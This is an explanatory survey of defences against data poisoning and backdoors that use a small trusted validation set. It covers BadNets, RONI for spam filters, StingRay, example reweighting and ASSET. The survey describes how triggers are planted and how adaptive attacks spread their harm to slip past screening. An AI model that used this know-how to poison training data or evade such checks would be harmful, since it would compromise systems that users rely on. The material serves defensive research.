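# Defences against poisoned and backdoored models that rely on a trusted validation set

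## What a validation set is and why a defender would trust it

Someone who can tamper with a machine-learning model's training examples can change how the model behaves. Many defences against such tampering start from a small set of examples, often a few hundred, that the defender knows or believes to be clean. The defender may use this set to filter the rest of the data, to examine a trained model or to repair one. A clean set contains no examples of the attack, so it is not obvious how it could help to reveal or remove the attack.

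### Training, validation and test data

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one of a fixed list of labels, called classes. A classifier's behaviour depends on numerical parameters, often millions of them in a neural network. Training adjusts these so that the outputs match the labels as closely as possible on a large set of examples, the training set. In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise the sum of L(f_θ(x), y) over all training pairs (x, y), where f_θ(x) is the model's output for the input x, y is the label, and L, the loss, grows with the disagreement between them.

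A model can do well on its training set by memorising it, so developers hold some labelled data back. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a review of attacks and defences, describe the usual division. Developers use the test set to estimate how often the finished model will err on new inputs, and the validation set to make choices that training does not settle by itself, such as the number of layers in the network or when to stop training. People also use the term more loosely, and a customer who tries out a downloaded model on some of her own pictures may well call those a validation set too. For defence, it matters only that the defender holds the examples and trusts them to be clean.

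### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means changing training data to damage or steer the model trained on it. The attacker may need very little access. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, where anyone can post. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted less than a day, and campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

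Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and NIST notes that the damage usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. A backdoor is harder to detect because it is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a patch of pixels or a phrase. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies any face as Bill Gates when a particular symbol is in the picture.

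Suppose a developer wants to train a model to sort small photographs into ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, and has gathered 50,000 labelled photographs from various suppliers. One supplier is an attacker, who takes 500 photographs of all kinds, paints a white square of three by three pixels into the corner of each, and changes the label to "truck". When the developer trains the model as usual, it learns what cats and ships look like from the 49,500 untouched photographs. The labels on the other 500 conflict with what it learns there unless it takes the square into account. The trained model still recognises an ordinary cat, but it classifies any photograph with the white square in the corner as a truck. The square is the trigger, and "truck" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

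The attacker did not interfere with the training process and did not need to. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) explains that because most of the data is clean and a large network has spare capacity, ordinary training produces the backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean images.

Someone looking through the 50,000 photographs might notice a cat labelled "truck". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures that do show trucks and leaves their labels unchanged, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. According to NIST, such attacks typically need more poisoned examples but are more realistic, because the attacker often doesn't control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis service, but its label may come from antivirus signatures.

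Two figures describe the state of a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. Zeng and colleagues exclude pictures that already belong to the target class, which is sensible, since classifying a truck with a white square as "truck" doesn't show that the trigger worked. The attacker wants both figures high, while the defender wants to bring the ASR near zero without lowering clean accuracy.

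### Why validation accuracy misses a backdoor

The obvious precaution is to test the model on held-out images before using it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack, already assumes that the customer does this. The customer pays an outside firm to train a network, tests it on private validation images and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a set level. The firm is malicious but never sees those images.

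Their first experiments used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, they trained a backdoored network to classify the first digit as the second when the pixel was present. A network without a backdoor misclassified about 0.5% of clean digits. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and for some pairs slightly lower. The ASR, the share of digits with the bright pixel that got the attacker's label, was at least 99.91%. The paper concludes that "validation testing alone is not sufficient to detect our attack".

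A backdoor can leave validation accuracy almost unchanged because that accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, and the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs don't contain. Gu and his co-authors checked that the corner where they put their trigger was dark in every clean digit. In the truck example, an honest model might classify 950 of 1,000 validation photographs correctly and the backdoored one 949. A bigger set would not help, because accuracy on photographs without a white square doesn't depend on how the model responds to the square, whether there are 1,000 photographs or 100,000.

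Backdoored and honest models do not always match this closely on clean data. Gu and colleagues also backdoored a detector of US traffic signs so that it would read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The honest detector averaged 90.0% on clean signs. The backdoored versions averaged 89.3% with a yellow square as the sticker, 87.1% with a bomb and 90.2% with a flower, and they took more than 90% of stickered stop signs for speed-limit signs. But the bomb version's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was only 76.3%, against 88.3% for the honest detector. A customer would probably have noticed that gap if they had an honest detector for comparison, but a customer who has outsourced the training may not have one. The attack also worked outside the dataset. The researchers photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector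 labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### What clean examples are good for

If a plain accuracy score isn't enough, the defender can use the clean examples as a baseline, a record of what normal data looks like and how a model responds to it. How the defender uses this baseline depends on what else is available.

- With access to the training data, the defender can score each training example by how well it fits the clean ones, and drop the misfits or give them less weight.
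- With only a finished model, the defender can search it for a trigger. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, look for the smallest change that, added to clean pictures of one class, moves most of them into another. Where there is a backdoor, a suspiciously small change is enough.
- The defender can also retrain the model on clean examples in the hope of erasing the backdoor, a repair known as purification. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, first train on clean pictures with random wrong labels, so that the model forgets everything, and then on the right labels, so that it relearns only its proper task.
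- If a detector gives each input a suspicion score, clean inputs show which scores are ordinary. The defender can then set the alarm so that only, say, 1% of clean inputs trip it. The share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags is its false positive rate.
- In federated learning, many participants (clients) keep their data to themselves and send a central server only updates to a shared model. The server cannot inspect the data, but it can judge the updates against clean data of its own, which *FLTrust* (2020) calls a "root dataset".

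*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how pictures without a trigger can expose pictures with one. It first trains a classifier on the suspect data, without removing the backdoor. It then extracts each picture's features, the list of numbers that an inner layer of the network computes from it. For a training picture labelled "truck", it takes the features of 30 clean truck pictures and finds the weighted average, with no negative weights, that comes closest to the picture's own features. Subtracting this average leaves the residual, the part of the picture's features that the clean trucks cannot account for.

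A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, since a clean picture may show a truck at an odd angle. But such oddities tend to differ from picture to picture, whereas a trigger can shift every poisoned picture's residual in the same direction. The method therefore searches each class for a direction that many residuals share. It picks out the classes where this shared shift is far stronger than in the others, and flags the pictures in those classes whose residuals extend furthest in that direction. To set the cutoff, it rebuilds each clean picture from the other clean pictures in its class, treating it like a suspect picture, and aims for a limit that about 1% of clean pictures would exceed.

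Across twelve attacks and three image datasets, Yang and colleagues caught on average more than 99.5% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. Retraining on the remaining pictures brought the average attack success rate (ASR) below 1%. These strong results have two limits. First, the method compares classes on the assumption that only one is the target, so an attacker who targeted most classes at once would leave few normal ones for comparison. Second, the averages exclude three of the four clean-label attacks on the two harder datasets, because those attacks never reached an ASR of 80% in the researchers' experiments.

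### Where the clean examples come from

A security paper usually states a threat model, which describes what the attacker and the defender each know and can do. Papers tend to introduce the clean set there, in a sentence or two. Huster and Ekwedike (2021) write in *TOP* that they "presume the validation set to be clean and correctly labeled" because the defender can verify or spot-check it by hand. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes "a small clean validation set (e.g., 10 benign samples per class)". *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes the defender has a small reference dataset "sampled from the same distribution as the model's training data".

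Papers often justify the assumption by precedent. The prototype paper and Yang and colleagues both adopt it because earlier work did, and Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call it standard in *SoK*, their survey of 183 backdoor defences. Zeng and colleagues, who call the clean set the "base set", observed in 2022 that most defences relied on such a set and that hardly anyone had discussed whether defenders could get one.

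Some researchers argue that a defender can obtain clean data. Zhu and colleagues note that people who use a model tend to have their own test data, and that trusted parties publish benchmarks. Their example is ImageNet, a public image collection that comes with md5 fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the files that change if the files are altered. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis consider independent clean data "not a strong assumption", because if a developer trained a dog-breed classifier on one public database, the defender can use another.

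Each of these sources gives a slightly different assurance. A fingerprint shows that a file is the one the publisher released, but it doesn't help if the publisher took pictures from the open web that somebody had already poisoned. A second database of dogs is independent of the first only if the two drew on different websites. Zeng and colleagues tested hand-checking and found that people did well at spotting poisoned pictures with wrong labels, though they still missed many. Against clean-label attacks, which alter the picture slightly and leave the label alone, people were hardly better than a random draw. Hand-checking, which Huster and Ekwedike rely on, is therefore weakest against these attacks.

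### What the defender takes for granted

The phrase "a small clean validation set" packs in at least four assumptions, and a defence can fail on any of them.

The first assumption is that the validation set is clean. Contamination, meaning poisoned examples in the validation set itself, can severely weaken a defence even when it affects less than 1% of the set.

The validation set also has to resemble the data that the model will meet in use. Zhu and colleagues say that their repair depends on this, because the model relearns its task from the clean examples alone. They add, fairly, that all machine learning makes the same assumption about its training data. But a defender who uses a public benchmark in place of private data has less reason to expect that resemblance.

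According to Zeng and colleagues, a clean set smaller than 1% of the poisoned training set can be enough. The size needed depends heavily on the task. SCR uses thirty pictures per class, which comes to 300 for CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes and 50,000 training pictures. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training pictures but a hundred classes, so the same rule requires 3,000, or 6% of the training set's size. The *Selective Amnesia* repair needed clean data equal to only 0.1% of the training set on models from a public backdoor-detection competition, but 10% for the relearning step on three common image datasets.

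Finally, the attacker must not be able to alter the set or, in a stricter version of the requirement, even see it. Huster and Ekwedike give their attacker full control over training but no access to the validation data. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot influence the repair once the user has the model. They argue that an attacker who could do so could falsify the model's answers and would not need a backdoor.

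Keeping the examples secret does not keep the method secret. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Miller and colleagues, who call such attacks "reactive", point out that the attacker has the advantage of moving second. An attacker who knows that the defender will compare features with those of clean trucks doesn't need the defender's 30 trucks. He can practise on any trucks, adjusting the trigger until his poisoned pictures blend in. Results from a related problem, inputs altered to fool a model after training, are not encouraging. NIST reports that one team got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

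### Defenders with nothing clean

Some defenders cannot meet the first assumption because all their data comes from sources they don't trust. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the defender controls training but has only the suspect training set for data. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, call this setting the most practical and exceptionally difficult.

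Their own method, HARVEY, relies on the observation that networks usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. It trains a model to be as backdoored as possible and marks the examples this model fits best as suspects. It then uses an earlier version of the same model to recover clean examples marked by mistake, discards the remaining suspects, and trains a new model on all the other data. The ASR stayed below 2% in the worst case. In most of the tests, though, 10% of the training data was poisoned, which favours the defence because filtering generally works better when more of the data is poisoned. The reverse-engineering method of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis also needs no clean data. It looks for a small pattern that moves images into the target class when added and moves poisoned images out of that class when subtracted. On CIFAR-10, this cut the ASR to 4.9% or less for triggers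 too faint for people to notice.

Both methods lack a clean set, so they rely on an assumption about the attack instead. One assumes that the network learns poisoned examples easily, and the other that the trigger is faint. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, because research cited by NIST shows that without one, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. For example, if an honest supplier's photographs all show trucks and all have the supplier's logo in the corner, the logo predicts "truck" just as the attacker's white square does.

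A defender with a clean validation set can assume less about the attack but must assume more about the data. Suppose some training photographs of trucks show a logo, and the defender has 30 clean photographs of trucks to compare them with. If clean photographs from other sources show the logo too, the defender can tell that it is harmless. If all 30 come from suppliers without logos, honest training photographs that show the logo may look poisoned.

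## A spam filter that tests each message before learning from it

One of the earliest defences to rely on trusted data protected a spam filter. In 2008, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker could ruin such a filter just by sending it email to learn from. They proposed testing how each new message would affect the filter's performance on trusted mail before letting the filter learn from it.

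### Two attacks on SpamBayes

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, worked with SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. Leaving aside a correction for rare words, it gives each word w the score

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w)),

where s(w) is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h(w) is the share of legitimate emails that do. For a new message, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a single number between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate and one above 0.9 as spam. The filter marks anything in between as "unsure".

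Spam changes, so users have to retrain the filter regularly on the mail they receive. Anyone who can send them an email can contribute training data. The researchers assumed that the attacker writes the body of his emails but not the headers, and that all his emails enter the training set labelled as spam. Because those labels are correct, checking them would not expose the attack.

A dictionary attack aims to make a spam filter misfile so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off. The attacker sends emails containing as many words as possible, such as an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the filter learns to treat all those words as signs of spam. For example, if the training set has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and "quarterly" appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam, the word's spam score is 0.09. After the filter trains on 101 dictionary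 emails as spam, 106 of 5,101 spam emails contain the word, and its score rises to 0.68.

In his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) measured the damage from adding 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, to 10,000 ordinary ones. When the attack emails contained the words in an English dictionary, the filter misclassified 18% of legitimate mail. When they contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings, it misclassified 37%. In a simulation where they contained every possible word, it misclassified 96%.

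The English-dictionary emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained seven times as many words as the entire original training set. A limit on message length would stop them in that form, but the attacker could split the dictionary across more emails. The thesis also reprints real emails that look like they could be attacks of this kind, since they are full of unusual words and advertise nothing.

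A focused attack targets one email that the attacker expects the victim to receive. For example, a company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam that mentions a rival's name, products and employees, so that the filter hides the rival's bid. In the 2008 experiments, guessing 30% of the target email's words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the targeted emails, with 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000. Nelson later repeated the experiment with only longer emails as targets and an attacker who knew exactly half the words. Adding 101 attack emails to an inbox of 10,000 then caused the filter to misclassify the target more than 90% of the time.

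### Reject On Negative Impact

The Berkeley defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures what each candidate message would do to the filter. The 2008 version works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool of mail, half of them spam.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the 50 validation messages and count how many more mistakes the second one makes.
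4. Do this for five separate draws and average the differences.
5. If the average harm is large, keep the candidate out of the training set.

In symbols, the harm done by a candidate Q is

harm(Q) = (1/5) Σᵢ [eᵢ(Tᵢ ∪ {Q}) − eᵢ(Tᵢ)],

where Tᵢ is the i-th set of 20 training messages and eᵢ counts a filter's errors on the i-th validation set.

The researchers tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 copies of each of seven kinds of dictionary email. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between these figures catches all the attack emails and flags none of the ordinary spam, but the researchers knew both figures before choosing a cut-off.

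Each validation set held only about 25 legitimate messages, and learning from one ordinary spam email could make the filter misclassify more than a sixth of them. The effect was this large because the training sets were tiny. Adding one email to a set of 20 can change a filter a great deal, but the effect of adding it to 10,000 would usually be too small to measure.

RONI works against dictionary attacks even though the validation set contains no attack emails. These attacks make the filter misclassify ordinary legitimate mail, and the validation set contains enough of that mail to reveal the errors.

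Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, ran a larger test with a cut-off chosen in advance. They used training and validation sets of 100 messages each and called the latter "quiz sets". They first measured the effect of 50 calibration messages from the trusted pool to learn how much change was normal. They rejected any candidate if the change it caused in accuracy, on either spam or legitimate mail, was more than three standard deviations below the median change. RONI again caught every dictionary email, but it also rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam.

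The table shows the share of legitimate emails that the filter classified correctly after training, with attack emails making up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000. For focused attacks, it shows the share of targeted emails.

| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
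| Focused, attacker knows 10% of the words | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, attacker knows 50% of the words | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, attacker knows all the words | 0% | 21% |

Without an attack, RONI slightly lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail but raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%, apparently because some ordinary emails do more harm than good in training. Barreno and colleagues say RONI may also make the filter slower to learn new kinds of spam, though they could not say whether this would matter in practice. A user might label such a message correctly, but RONI might reject it because it resembles legitimate mail more than older spam. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) reports a similar problem with honest participants whose data differs from the validation set. According to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018),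 it was still an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without also excluding clean but unfamiliar data.

### Why the focused attack gets through

RONI did badly against focused attacks because they target an email that hasn't arrived yet. If an attack email contains the names of a rival bidder and its staff, a filter trained on it will treat those names as signs of spam. But if no validation email mentions them, the filter's decisions on the validation set don't change and the measured harm is close to zero. Similarly, an ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor when none of the test inputs contain its trigger.

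The attack is somewhat easier to catch when the attacker knows more about the target. RONI removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Barreno and colleagues think the extra words overlap more with other people's mail, so some of the damage shows up in the validation set. Even then, the filter still misfiled about four in five of the targeted emails.

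An attacker can also try to make a model fail on one kind of ordinary input, rather than on a single email. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied such attacks in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* and proved that under some assumptions no defence can stop them. A validation set may well include a few inputs of the targeted kind, but perhaps too few to reveal the attack. If they make up 1% of the data, 100 validation examples will contain about one, and a single extra mistake is hard to tell from chance.

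### Moving the thresholds instead

The Berkeley researchers also tried a defence that keeps every message but changes the score cut-offs for "legitimate" and "spam". A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it usually raises spam scores too. If spam still scores higher than legitimate mail, new cut-offs could separate the two again.

This dynamic threshold defence trains the filter on half of the training mail and scores the other half. For any possible cut-off t, it counts the messages on the wrong side and computes what share of them are spam:

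g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t).

It sets the lower cut-off where this share is 5% and the upper cut-off where the share is 95%. A variant with a narrower "unsure" band uses 10% and 90%. The held-out half serves as a validation set, but it comes from the same mail as the training half, so it can contain attack emails.

With the new cut-offs, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam, however large the dictionary attack, and marked only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it marked almost all spam "unsure" too, even when attack emails made up 1% of the inbox. A user would have to look through that spam to find the legitimate messages mixed in with it.

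### Testing against a known victim

If RONI misses focused attacks because the validation set doesn't contain the target, an obvious remedy is to test on the target itself. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) did this in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* with a variant called target-aware RONI, or tRONI. It starts from a mistake the defender has already noticed, such as a malicious app that a malware detector let through. The defender draws small subsets of the training data that still produce classifiers that label this app correctly, adds a candidate example to each, and retrains. If too many of the new classifiers mislabel the app, the defender discards the candidate. Further rounds use stricter thresholds.

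*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that this assumes the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to misclassify. tRONI is therefore more useful for finding the cause of a known failure than for preventing one.

Suciu and colleagues also designed an attack, StingRay, that often defeats both versions. It spreads the harm over many poisoned examples, each of which looks ordinary and has little effect by itself. Suppose a model has to shift by 50 units before it misclassifies the target, and each poisoned example shifts it by one. A defender who tests the 50 examples one at a time will find each nearly harmless, but a model trained on all of them will misclassify the target.

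StingRay succeeded in half of its attempts against an Android malware detector, using 77 poisoned apps on average, while the detector kept 99% of its overall performance. The researchers tried the defences on 97 successful attacks for which RONI finished running. RONI undid none of them and tRONI undid 15%. tRONI undid 40% of the attacks on a system that predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit, but the system's performance fell to 67% of its original level.

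The comparison is a little unfair because Suciu and colleagues ran RONI without a clean validation set. A clean one would probably not have helped much, though, since the attack barely affected ordinary performance. Stricter thresholds catch more of the poisoned examples but also produce more false positives, and the attacker can respond by making each example even weaker. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) describes a similar failure in models that predict a number instead of a class. The poisoned points there resembled ordinary data, and RONI missed them because it finds only points with a large effect.

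### The price of retraining

RONI also needs a lot of computation. With five draws per candidate, screening 10,000 emails means training 50,000 small filters and classifying validation messages 2.5 million times. This is feasible for SpamBayes because training it mostly means counting words. Even so, Barreno and colleagues found that their unoptimised version made training take roughly 100 times as long.

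This defence takes far more computation with neural networks. Suciu and colleagues did not run either version on their image classifier because they would have had to train over 50,000 networks for each threshold. If each network took ten minutes to train, one threshold would take almost a year on a single machine. Smaller training sets would make this faster, but a network trained on 20 photographs learns too little for its mistakes to be very informative.

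Neural networks also vary from one training run to the next, because training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) examined how removing single examples changed a small network's output. The output varied so much between runs that the effect of any one example was visible only after averaging over a very large number of runs. A defender might therefore need to retrain many times for each example. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) calls RONI "sample-inefficient" and adds that it does not specify how to draw the subsets, which affects how many poisoned examples the defender finds and how many clean ones they wrongly flag.

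Testing examples in groups is one way to save work. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, consider data from sensor networks in which a tamper-proof record identifies the device that produced each measurement. They train the model with and without all the data from one device and compare the results on trusted data. In one simulation, ten honest devices supplied 1,000 examples and two compromised ones supplied 200, so the defender had to judge 12 groups instead of 1,200 examples. The method began to help with about 100 trusted examples and came close to perfect detection with 380. It also generally outperformed RONI, because the damage from one device's poisoned examples is easier to detect when they are tested together.

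Grouping messages could therefore expose poisoned ones that seem harmless individually, provided they come from a few sources and their harm shows up on the trusted data. An attacker who spreads them over hundreds of email accounts, or who causes only one future message to be misclassified, would still be hard to catch.

Another option is to estimate an example's effect without retraining. Influence functions use the trained model's derivatives to predict how its loss on a chosen input would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. *Under the Influence* (2026) derives them step by step. The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which is rarely true of a large network. Even for simpler models, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) found that the standard estimate typically understates the effect of removing a set of examples. A defence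 can also use gradients to give suspicious examples less weight during training, rather than accept or reject each one.

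## Weighting and cleaning training data with a few verified examples

RONI retrains a model to test whether one message does harm. With a neural network, a defender can roughly estimate this from a single training step. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) shows how to do this throughout training, weighting each example according to how much it would help the model on a small clean validation set.

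This work addressed training data with wrong labels, or with far more examples of some classes than of others, rather than data poisoned by attackers. Earlier methods weighted each example by its loss, but the two problems call for opposite rules. High-loss examples should get less weight when many labels are wrong, because a high loss suggests a bad example, but more weight when a class is rare, because a high loss often marks one of the examples the model most needs. A developer with both problems can't tell from the training data alone which rule to follow, but can find out using a clean and balanced validation set.

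### One trial step

At each step of training, the program draws a batch of examples, often a hundred or so, and computes the gradient of each example's loss. The gradient contains one number for each parameter that measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Ordinary training averages these gradients and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

Ideally, the defender would train a full model for every possible set of weights and keep the weights that gave the lowest validation loss. That would take even more computation than RONI, so Ren and colleagues look only one step ahead. Suppose example i has weight εᵢ and gradient gᵢ. From parameters θ, a step of size α leads to

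θ̂(ε) = θ − α Σᵢ εᵢgᵢ.

Let V be the average loss on the validation examples and g_v its gradient at θ. By the chain rule, starting from weights of zero, V changes with εᵢ at the rate

∂V/∂εᵢ = −α (g_v · gᵢ).

The dot product g_v · gᵢ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, giving the example more weight lowers the validation loss. If it is negative, more weight raises the loss. The method replaces negative values with zero and scales the rest so that they sum to one:

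wᵢ = max(0, g_v · gᵢ) / Σⱼ max(0, g_v · gⱼ).

It then takes the real step with these weights. If no example in the batch helps, every weight is zero.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the validation gradient is (1, 0) and the batch has three examples.

| Example | Gradient | Dot product with (1, 0) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | (−1, 3) | −1 | 0 |
| C | (0.5, −2) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

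The weighted gradient is (1.7, 0.4), so a small step lowers the validation loss by about 1.7α. An equal average of the three gradients would be (0.5, 0.67) and would lower it by only 0.5α.

Most of example C's gradient lies in the second direction, where the validation gradient is zero. That part doesn't affect the example's weight, but the training step still includes it.

The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training, which is far cheaper than retraining for each example. (A similar comparison, made between whole updates instead of single examples, can give trust scores to clients in federated learning.)

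Ren and colleagues replaced 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 with wrong ones and gave their weighting method 1,000 clean images. It reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training, but random weights reached 86.1% without any clean images. The researchers think random weights make it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels. When all the wrong labels named the same class, the method reached 86.7% with ten clean images per class, while random weights reached only 69.5%. Simpler methods that finished by training on the same clean images reached 85% to 86%, so the validation set seems to have mattered more than the weighting rule in this setting. Reducing the set to 15 images in total lowered the method's accuracy by only about two points.

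### Learning a curve from loss to weight

Because the method computes each weight afresh, an example's weight can jump about during training. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, replaced the separate weights with a function. A small network with one hidden layer takes an example's loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The training program updates this weighting network alongside the classifier:

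1. Take a trial step with the current weights.
2. Measure the resulting classifier's loss on the clean examples, which the paper calls "meta-data", and adjust the weighting network to reduce it.
3. Go back and take the real step with the new weights.

The adjustment depends on the same dot product. If an example's gradient points in a similar direction to the average clean gradient, the weighting network learns to give more weight to examples with losses of that size.

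The learned curve gave examples less weight as their loss rose when 40% of labels were wrong, and more weight when the classes were uneven in size. On a million clothing photographs from shopping sites, labelled from the sellers' own text, the weight rose with the loss and then fell, so hard examples got extra weight unless they were so hard that the label was probably wrong. Learning the curve means that a developer doesn't have to guess the right one in advance.

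The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly after training with randomly changed labels. Both weighting methods had 1,000 clean images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no wrong labels | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 | 51.1 | 30.9 |
| Ren and colleagues | 92.4 | 86.9 | 82.2 | 60.8 | 48.2 |
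| Shu and colleagues | 94.5 | 89.3 | 84.1 | 67.7 | 58.8 |

Both methods reduce accuracy somewhat when no labels are wrong, though Meta-Weight-Net reduces it less. Both also rely on the whole validation set being clean, so a poisoned example in it would shift the weights in the attacker's favour.

### Wrong labels conflict with clean data, but triggers may not

A simple example shows why gradients expose wrong labels. A model that has not yet learned to tell cats from trucks gives each a probability of 0.5. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Listing cat first, this is (0.5 − 1, 0.5 − 0) = (−0.5, 0.5) for a correctly labelled cat and (0.5, −0.5) for a cat labelled "truck". The dot product of the two is −0.5. Ren and colleagues show that the dot product of two examples' full gradients is a sum over layers, where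 each layer contributes a product like this one multiplied by the similarity of the layer's inputs. Two cats have similar inputs, so the sum is negative and the mislabelled cat gets no weight.

Suppose a clean-label backdoor adds a white square to pictures of trucks, and the last layer receives two features, one for looking like a truck and one for the square. A clean truck has features (1, 0) and a poisoned truck has (1, 1). Their dot product is 1, the same as for two clean trucks, and the labels agree, so the poisoned truck scores as well as a clean one. Training on it also strengthens the link between the square and "truck". The score doesn't reflect this because no validation picture has a square, so the validation gradient is zero in that direction. Like example C above, the poisoned truck is helpful in the direction that the clean data covers and harmful in one that it doesn't.

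If the attacker instead paints the square on cats and relabels them as trucks, the poisoned pictures conflict with clean cats at first. But once the model has learned that the square means "truck", it fits those pictures well, so their gradients shrink and the conflict weakens.

All this is inference, because neither Ren and colleagues nor Shu and colleagues tested backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) provides some indirect support. It estimated how much each training example affects the model's output on other examples, and found that poisoned examples generally affected other poisoned examples more than they affected clean ones.

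The closest experiments used related scores to rank training examples from worst to best, with mixed results. *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2024) found that influence functions did as well as the best methods at finding wrong labels but struggled to find pictures with a trigger, which fits the argument. But *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) had good results with a score that adds up how much the clean validation loss changed each time the model trained on a given example. This score was one of the two best methods at finding 2,500 relabelled pictures with a trigger among 50,000.

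A possible explanation is that influence functions examine the finished model, which has already learned the trigger, whereas a running total includes the early steps, when relabelled pictures still conflict with clean ones. If so, a running total should do worse when the labels are correct. Just and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack, with 50 poisoned pictures meant to make the model misclassify one particular photograph. Their method had to remove 11,000 pictures to catch 80% of the poisoned ones, and the best alternative had to remove well over twice as many. However, this attack uses no trigger, and 50 pictures are hard to find by any method.

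Another weakness of Meta-Weight-Net is that it always gives two examples with the same loss the same weight, and loss alone is not enough to tell poisoned examples from clean ones. According to *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), networks learn stronger backdoors faster, so the poisoned examples can soon have a low loss. When labels are wrong, the weighting network learns to favour examples with low losses, so it would then favour the poisoned ones too. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) reports the opposite problem at a later stage of its own training procedure, where some clean but hard examples have losses as high as the poisoned ones.

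A defender can also use the clean set to make poisoned examples easier to detect. *ASSET* (2023) first adjusts a model to minimise a loss on clean examples, then adjusts it to maximise the same loss on the whole training set. The two adjustments largely offset each other for clean training examples, but poisoned examples are affected mainly by the second, so their loss ends up higher. In tests of 56 attack settings, *ASSET* was the only method tested that reliably detected poisoned data in all of them.

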